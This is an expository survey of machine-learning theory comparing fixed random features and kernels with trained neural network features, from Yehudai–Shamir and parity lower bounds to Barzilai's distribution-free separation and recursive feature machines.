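Fixed random features can fail to fit even a linear target. Suppose the target is w*·x, where w* has length 1 and x has d coordinates, and the features are m < d random linear functions w_j·x. Every weighted sum of the features is a linear function whose weight vector lies in the span of the w_j, a random m-dimensional subspace. On average, this subspace contains a fraction m/d of the squared length of w*, and the rest is error. With 100 input coordinates and 50 features, the error is on average half of the squared length of w*.

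For the ReLU unit, Yehudai and Shamir built a periodic zigzag ψ from 6d² + 1 ReLU units that share one direction w and differ in their offsets. If w is a random vector of length d, ψ(w·x) rises and falls many times over the range of typical inputs. Any fixed function f is then almost uncorrelated with ψ(w·x), because their squared correlation, averaged over directions w, is at most 20 exp(−cd) times the mean square of f, for some constant c. A sum of fixed features with modest weights therefore cannot fit the zigzag in a typical direction. Adding up fits to all the ReLU units would fit the zigzag, so the features must also fail to fit at least one of the units.

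The theorem says that a mean squared error of at most 1/50 requires

m × (largest output weight) ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴).

This holds for every direction w* if the features start with a random linear layer, which includes deep random networks. For arbitrary features, including kernel functions centred on training inputs, it holds for at least one direction.

The target in this theorem has a weight vector of length d³, so its variance is of order d⁶ if the kink is near the centre of the data. For d = 10, an error of 1/50 is then about six parts in a hundred million of the variance. The theorem is compatible with the polynomial staircase, because fixed features can learn any fixed share of a ReLU's variance with polynomially many units, but cannot reach this precision. The share of a ReLU's variance above degree s shrinks only like s^(−3/2), so a precision of order d^(−6) takes polynomials of degree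 about d⁴, and there are exponentially many of those.

Gradient descent on a single trainable unit learns such a target from Gaussian inputs. Most existing proofs omit the offset b*, which the lower bound needs, but Yehudai and Shamir did not think this was a real obstacle.

### Quadratic targets

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, calculated the gap exactly for quadratic targets x·Bx, again with Gaussian inputs, and with the activation u². They assumed unlimited data, so the error comes only from what each model can represent. Their formulas are exact only for large d. For d = 100 and a target that is the sum of the squares of ten inputs, the formulas give the following errors, as shares of the target's variance.

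| Hidden units | Output weights only | Tangent approximation | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 91% | 50% |
| 20 | 98% | 66% | 0% |
| 100 | 95% | 0% | 0% |

The tangent approximation fits the target along the random directions of the input weights. The fully trained network turns its input weights towards the directions in which the target curves most, so ten units are enough.

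The tangent approximation catches up at 100 units, where the random directions span the whole input space and it represents the target exactly. It then has 10,000 trainable weights, many more than a ten-unit network. The authors expected the gap to persist at larger widths for polynomials of higher degree. The staircase theorem supports this, since it implies that the tangent approximation needs about d² units for a cubic target.

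### Sparse parities

A parity of k bits is the product of k chosen entries of an input whose d entries are each +1 or −1. The learner does not know which k entries were chosen. Daniely and Malach (2020) proved in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* that no small set of fixed features can fit all such parities.

When the inputs are uniformly random, different parities are uncorrelated with each other. The squared correlations of one feature with all the parities therefore add up to at most 1, if its values lie between −1 and 1. For k ≤ d/16 there are at least 16^k parities of k bits, so a feature's average squared correlation with them is at most 16^(−k). Daniely and Malach measured error by the hinge loss max(1 − y f(x), 0), which is 1 for a model that always outputs zero. With N features and an output-weight vector of length at most B, the loss on some parity is at least

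1 − √(2N) B/2^k.

For k = 30, a million features and B = 1,000, this is above 0.998.

Uniform inputs are also hard for gradient descent, because no single bit carries any information about the label. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) reports the common belief that any algorithm needs d^Ω(k) steps to learn a parity from slightly noisy labels, where Ω(k) means at least a constant times k. According to *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), the examples look like random noise until the learner has found the right set of bits.

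Daniely and Malach therefore changed the inputs. Half of them are uniform, and in the other half the k relevant bits, where k is odd, are all equal. The product of an odd number of equal bits is their common value, so each relevant bit has correlation ½ with the label, and the irrelevant bits have none. Fixed features still fail on the uniform half.

The first gradient step can now find the relevant bits. The network starts with its units in pairs that cancel, so its output is zero and the step changes a unit's weight for each bit in proportion to the average of (label × bit) over the inputs that activate the unit. This average is almost zero for irrelevant bits, but large and nearly equal across the relevant bits. Weight decay of the right strength erases the starting weights in the same step. Many units then receive a multiple of the sum s of the relevant bits as their input.

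The parity depends only on this sum. For k = 3, the values s = −3, −1, 1, 3 correspond to the labels −1, 1, −1, 1, and the function

s + 2 − 2 max(s + 1, 0) + 2 max(s − 1, 0)

gives exactly these labels. The output weights only have to fit a zigzag in one variable, which is easy.

The result depends heavily on the choice of inputs. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that, with this distribution, some units have good enough features after one step and need no further improvement. But the trained network also learns the uniform half. If it errs on 1% of all inputs, it errs on at most 2% of the uniform ones, which it could hardly have learned from uniform examples alone. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in general. Learning can become tractable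 when the training inputs come from a different distribution than the test inputs, with labels from the same target.

### How one gradient step finds the relevant directions

Gradient descent can also find the relevant directions when the input distribution contains no information about them. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, used standard normal inputs and a target that is a polynomial of degree p in r unknown directions, with r much smaller than the input dimension d. Their training has three parts.

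1. Fit a linear function to the labels and subtract it.
2. Take one large gradient step on the input weights, with weight decay that erases the starting weights.
3. Draw new random offsets, and fit the output weights with an ℓ2 penalty.

In the second part, the change in w_j is proportional to the average of y·x over the examples on which unit j is active. For Gaussian inputs and a ReLU unit whose starting weights w_j have length 1, this average is close to

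Hw_j/√(2π),

where H is the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the inputs. The target does not change along irrelevant directions, so Hw_j lies in the span of the relevant ones wherever w_j pointed before. For example, if the target is x₁x₂, a unit with weights (w₁, w₂, w₃, …) moves in the direction (w₂, w₁, 0, 0, …).

This step needs roughly d² examples. Each component of a random vector of length 1 is about 1/√d, so the signal Hw_j has length about 1/√d if H is of order 1. Averaging n random vectors of length √d leaves sampling noise of length about √(d/n), which is smaller than the signal once n exceeds d².

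After the step, fitting the output weights is a random-feature problem in r dimensions. Damian and colleagues proved that the whole procedure needs on the order of d²r + dr^p examples, whereas a kernel needs d^p. With d = 100, r = 2 and p = 4, that is about 22,000 examples against 100 million, ignoring constants. Bach had shown that the solution of the variation-norm problem adapts to a few directions in this way, but without an algorithm to find it. Here gradient descent finds the directions, though only for this class of targets. The learned features can be reused for a new target that depends on the same directions, and refitting the output weights then takes on the order of r^p examples, regardless of d.

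The method needs H to have rank r, so that the step reveals every relevant direction. The target x₁³ − 3x₁ fails this condition, because its second derivative 6x₁ averages to zero.

Damian and colleagues subtract the linear part of the labels because it would otherwise dominate the gradient step. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) keep the linear part. Their target is a function of a single direction, and n, d and m grow in proportion. They take one gradient step, then run ridge regression on fresh data. The gradient step moves all units along almost the same direction, the average of y·x over the training examples, by amounts proportional to their output weights. This average points roughly along the target's direction.

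The result depends on the size of the step.

- A small step moves each input-weight vector, which has a length of about 1, by about 1/√m. This is comparable to the overlap of about 1/√d that a random vector already has with the target's direction. The new kernel is better than the initial one, but ridge regression with it has the same test error as with a noisy linear model, so it cannot beat the best linear function of the inputs.
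- A step √m times as large moves each vector by about its own length. The units then respond nonlinearly to the target's direction, and for certain targets ridge regression on these features beats the best linear function.

When n is proportional to d, fixed kernels learn only the linear part of a target, so one large gradient step is enough to outperform a wide range of them. The theorem for small steps requires a smooth, odd activation, and Ba and colleagues assumed throughout that the target has a linear part.

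### Fewer examples for harder targets

For targets without a useful linear or quadratic part, the relevant quantity is the information exponent, the lowest degree above zero at which the target has a component. It is 3 for x₁³ − 3x₁. Damian and colleagues proved a lower bound for learning such targets using only correlations between the labels and functions of the inputs. The bound suggests that these learners need roughly d^(p/2) examples or more for some polynomials of degree p in one direction. This number is heuristic, because the theorem assumes worst-case errors in the correlations, while sampling errors are random.

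Later work gradually reduced the number of examples that gradient descent needs. The table gives the order of magnitude of this number for the target x₁³ − 3x₁, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Examples | For d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, each example used once (Ben Arous and others, 2021) | d² | 10,000 |
| The same on a smoothed loss (Damian and others, 2023) | d^(3/2) | 1,000 |
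| Gradient descent that reuses examples (Jason Lee and others, 2024) | d | 100 |

Reusing examples helps because training can then use more than correlations with the label. After one step on an example, the network's output there depends on the label y, so a second step on the same example contains terms in y². For y = x₁³ − 3x₁, the average of y²(x₁² − 1) is 36, so y² has a quadratic component that y lacks. A direction in d dimensions has about d unknowns, so no method can do much better than d examples. For polynomials of one direction and Gaussian inputs, the number of examples needed is therefore largely settled at about d, up to logarithmic factors, although the methods that achieve this are not the standard way to train a network.

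### Feldman's question: every input distribution at once

Barzilai (2026) points out in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* that all these advantages hold for a specific input distribution. Until October 2026, it was an open question whether trained features have an advantage when the learner has to succeed on every input distribution.

The usual measure of what fixed features can do is the dimension complexity of a class of targets with labels ±1. It is the smallest number D of shared features for which every target in the class equals the sign of some weighted sum of those features at every input. If D is small, a linear classifier on these features can learn the class under any input distribution.

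Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, asked whether the converse holds. In the version stated by Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) in *VALG*, a fully connected ReLU network with S weights, trained for T steps of stochastic gradient descent, has an expected error below ¼ for every target in the class and every input distribution, and the question is whether D must then be at most a constant times TS. Feldman and colleagues asked the same about statistical-query learners, which receive only averages of chosen functions of input and label, each with an error of up to τ. The conjectured bound for q queries is a constant times q/τ².

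Parities cannot refute the conjecture, even though their dimension complexity is very large. A counterexample must be learnable on every input distribution, and gradient descent cannot learn parities efficiently on uniform inputs.

Two results pointed towards a positive answer. Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, proved that if gradient descent on small batches learns a class without any assumption on the inputs, then with high probability a polynomial number of random features can approximate the target. Zhang and colleagues gave the question to a system of AI agents, which proved a positive answer in the narrow case where the network has one hidden layer and no offsets, every target satisfies h(−x) = −h(x), and the error is below 1/(2(d + 1)). Since max(u, 0) − max(−u, 0) = u, f(x) − f(−x) is linear in x for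 such a network f, so every target it learns this accurately must be the sign of a linear function.

### Disjunctions of conjunctions

Patel (September 2026) showed in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* that the answer for statistical queries is no. Each input has m³ bits, split into m blocks of m² bits, where m now counts blocks instead of hidden units. A target has one conjunction per block. Each conjunction requires certain bits in its block to be on and certain others to be off, and the label is +1 if at least one of the m conjunctions holds. With m = 2, for instance, the input has eight bits, and a target could be "(bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off) or bit 6 is on".

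The lower bound comes from a 2010 theorem of Razborov and Sherstov. The labels of a suitable family of these targets form a table, with a row for each input and a column for each target. If D features can represent the whole class, some matrix of rank at most D has the same signs as this table. Razborov and Sherstov proved that every matrix with these signs has rank at least 2^Ω(m), so D is at least that large.

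Patel's learner uses the fact that a conjunction in the target never holds on an example labelled −1. If about half of the labels are +1, at least one of the m conjunctions holds on at least 1/(3m) of all inputs. Predicting +1 exactly when this conjunction holds is correct on every negative example and on the positive examples where it holds, so the accuracy is at least ½ + 1/(5m). A recent algorithm can find a conjunction nearly as good from the m² bits of one block with about 2^(m^(2/3)) queries, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Boosting, a standard way of combining many predictors that are slightly better than chance, then reduces the error to 1%.

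This learner is a specialised algorithm, not a way of training a neural network. Statistical queries are a common stand-in for gradient descent, but Barzilai notes that a task can be harder for one than for the other.

### Barzilai's two-stage training

A month later, Barzilai proved that gradient-based training of a ReLU network with one hidden layer learns the same class for every input distribution. The network has J hidden units per block. Each unit receives only the m² bits of its block and their negations, so exactly m² of its 2m² inputs are on. Training has two stages.

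1. Take one step on the hidden layer using a batch of B examples. Each weight moves by +1, −1 or 0, according to the sign of its gradient. For this step only, each unit's offset receives fresh random noise on every example.
2. Keep the hidden layer fixed and train the output weights by stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss, within a ball of limited radius.

The settings depend only on m and the desired error ε, not on the target or the input distribution.

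The noise in the first stage determines which examples a unit is active on. For a few units, it happens to select a small set of positive examples that all satisfy the same conjunction. The step then adds 1 to the unit's weight on each bit or negated bit that is on in at least one of these examples, and leaves its other weights unchanged. Since exactly m² bits and negated bits are on in every input, the unit's new input is a constant minus the number of those whose weights did not change.

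In a block of four bits, a unit might be active on 1100 and 1001, two positive examples of the conjunction "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off". The only entries that are off in both are "bit 3" and "not bit 1", which are exactly the two ways to violate the conjunction. The unit therefore counts violations on a new input, giving two for 0110 and none for 1101.

In larger blocks, a small set of examples leaves some harmless entries untouched as well, so the count can be too high. Adding an example that satisfies the conjunction but has more than r untouched entries on removes more than r entries from the untouched ones. This can happen at most 2m²/r times, because there are only 2m² entries at the start. A set of that size therefore exists for which few new examples that satisfy the conjunction have a count above r. The examples in the set come from the input distribution itself, so this holds for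 any input distribution.

The network still has to distinguish zero violations from 1 to r violations. A polynomial of degree about √r does this. The random starting weights remain after the first stage and provide enough random features to represent that polynomial, so r determines the width needed.

- For a unit to pick out a set of 2m²/r examples by chance, the network needs on the order of B^(m²/r) units, up to a constant factor in the exponent.
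- Representing the polynomial needs a width exponential in √r, up to logarithms.

The two exponents balance at r = m^(4/3), where both are about m^(2/3). For m = 1,000, a block has a million bits, r is 10,000, the set contains about 200 examples, and √r is 100. Without the learned count, the polynomial would have to handle up to m² violations, so its degree would be about m and the resources needed would grow exponentially in m, as in the lower bound.

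Barzilai's theorem bounds the number of examples times the number of weights, and hence the training time, by

exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))),

while the dimension complexity is at least 2^Ω(m). To compare the two, fix a time budget R and choose m accordingly. The network then learns the class within time R, but fixed features need a dimension of at least R^Ω((log R)^(1/3)), which is more than any power of R. Trained features can thus have a computational advantage that does not come from a convenient choice of inputs.

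This is compatible with Karchmer and Malach's average-case theorem, by which random features can approximate a typical target. Dimension complexity requires one set of features to represent every target exactly at every input. Karchmer and Malach show that it can be infinitely larger than their average-case measure.

Barzilai's network also differs from the one Zhang and colleagues asked about. Its wiring follows the blocks of the target, so it is not fully connected, and it is trained with a sign step and added noise. Barzilai answers the question for natural gradient-based algorithms in general, but leaves open whether ordinary stochastic gradient descent without noise can achieve a comparable separation.

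### How far the separations reach

Many of these theorems hold only at sizes far beyond any real network. With ε = 0.1 and the unknown constants left out, Barzilai's training bound falls below the lower bound for fixed features only at about 10⁸ blocks, or 10²⁴ input bits. For parities of seven bits, again without constants, Daniely and Malach's error bound needs more than 10¹⁵ hidden units and 10³⁴ inputs before each of its terms is smaller than 0.1. These numbers come from the proofs, and actual training may need far less. So the theorems show that a gap exists but don't predict its size for a given network.

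Damian and colleagues, Ba and colleagues, and Barzilai also use an unusual training procedure, in which they train the hidden layer for a single step and then fit the output weights separately. This makes the proofs possible because the problem is convex after the first step. In practice, people train all of a network's layers together for many steps, so the features can keep improving, but the theorems don't cover any later improvement.

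Fixed kernels learn some targets as well as a trained hidden layer does, including quadratic targets once the tangent approximation has more units than inputs. Yehudai and Shamir also proved that gradient descent on a wide network, using only random features, does about as well as the best low-degree polynomial with bounded coefficients. Their theorem assumes more than 10¹⁰⁰ units for quadratic polynomials of ten inputs and an activation with slope at most 1. Fixed kernels also match trained networks on images whose informative directions are the ones with the most variance.

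Finally, the lower bounds apply to features chosen without the labels, so they do not rule out kernel methods that adapt to the data. Follain and Bach's method, which learns projections inside a kernel, is one of these. Another is the recursive feature machine, which Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and others introduced in 2022. It uses a kernel such as

k(x, y) = exp(−√((x − y)ᵀM(x − y))/s),

where the matrix M determines how much each direction counts in the distance between two inputs. The method starts with M equal to the identity and repeats two steps.

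1. Fit kernel ridge regression with the current M.
2. Compute the gradient g of the fitted function at each training input, and set M to the average of the matrices ggᵀ.

For the target x₁x₂ with standard normal inputs, an accurate fit has the gradient (x₂, x₁, 0, 0, …). M then has ones in its first two diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so the next fit ignores every input except x₁ and x₂. Every round is an ordinary kernel fit, and the method never trains a neural network.

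The first round uses a fixed kernel, so the method can only start learning the relevant directions if that first fit contains some trace of them. This trace can be too weak to noticeably reduce the test error. Mallinar and others (2024) trained recursive feature machines on modular arithmetic. Test accuracy stayed at chance for several rounds and then rose sharply to nearly 100%, as it does in neural networks that grok.
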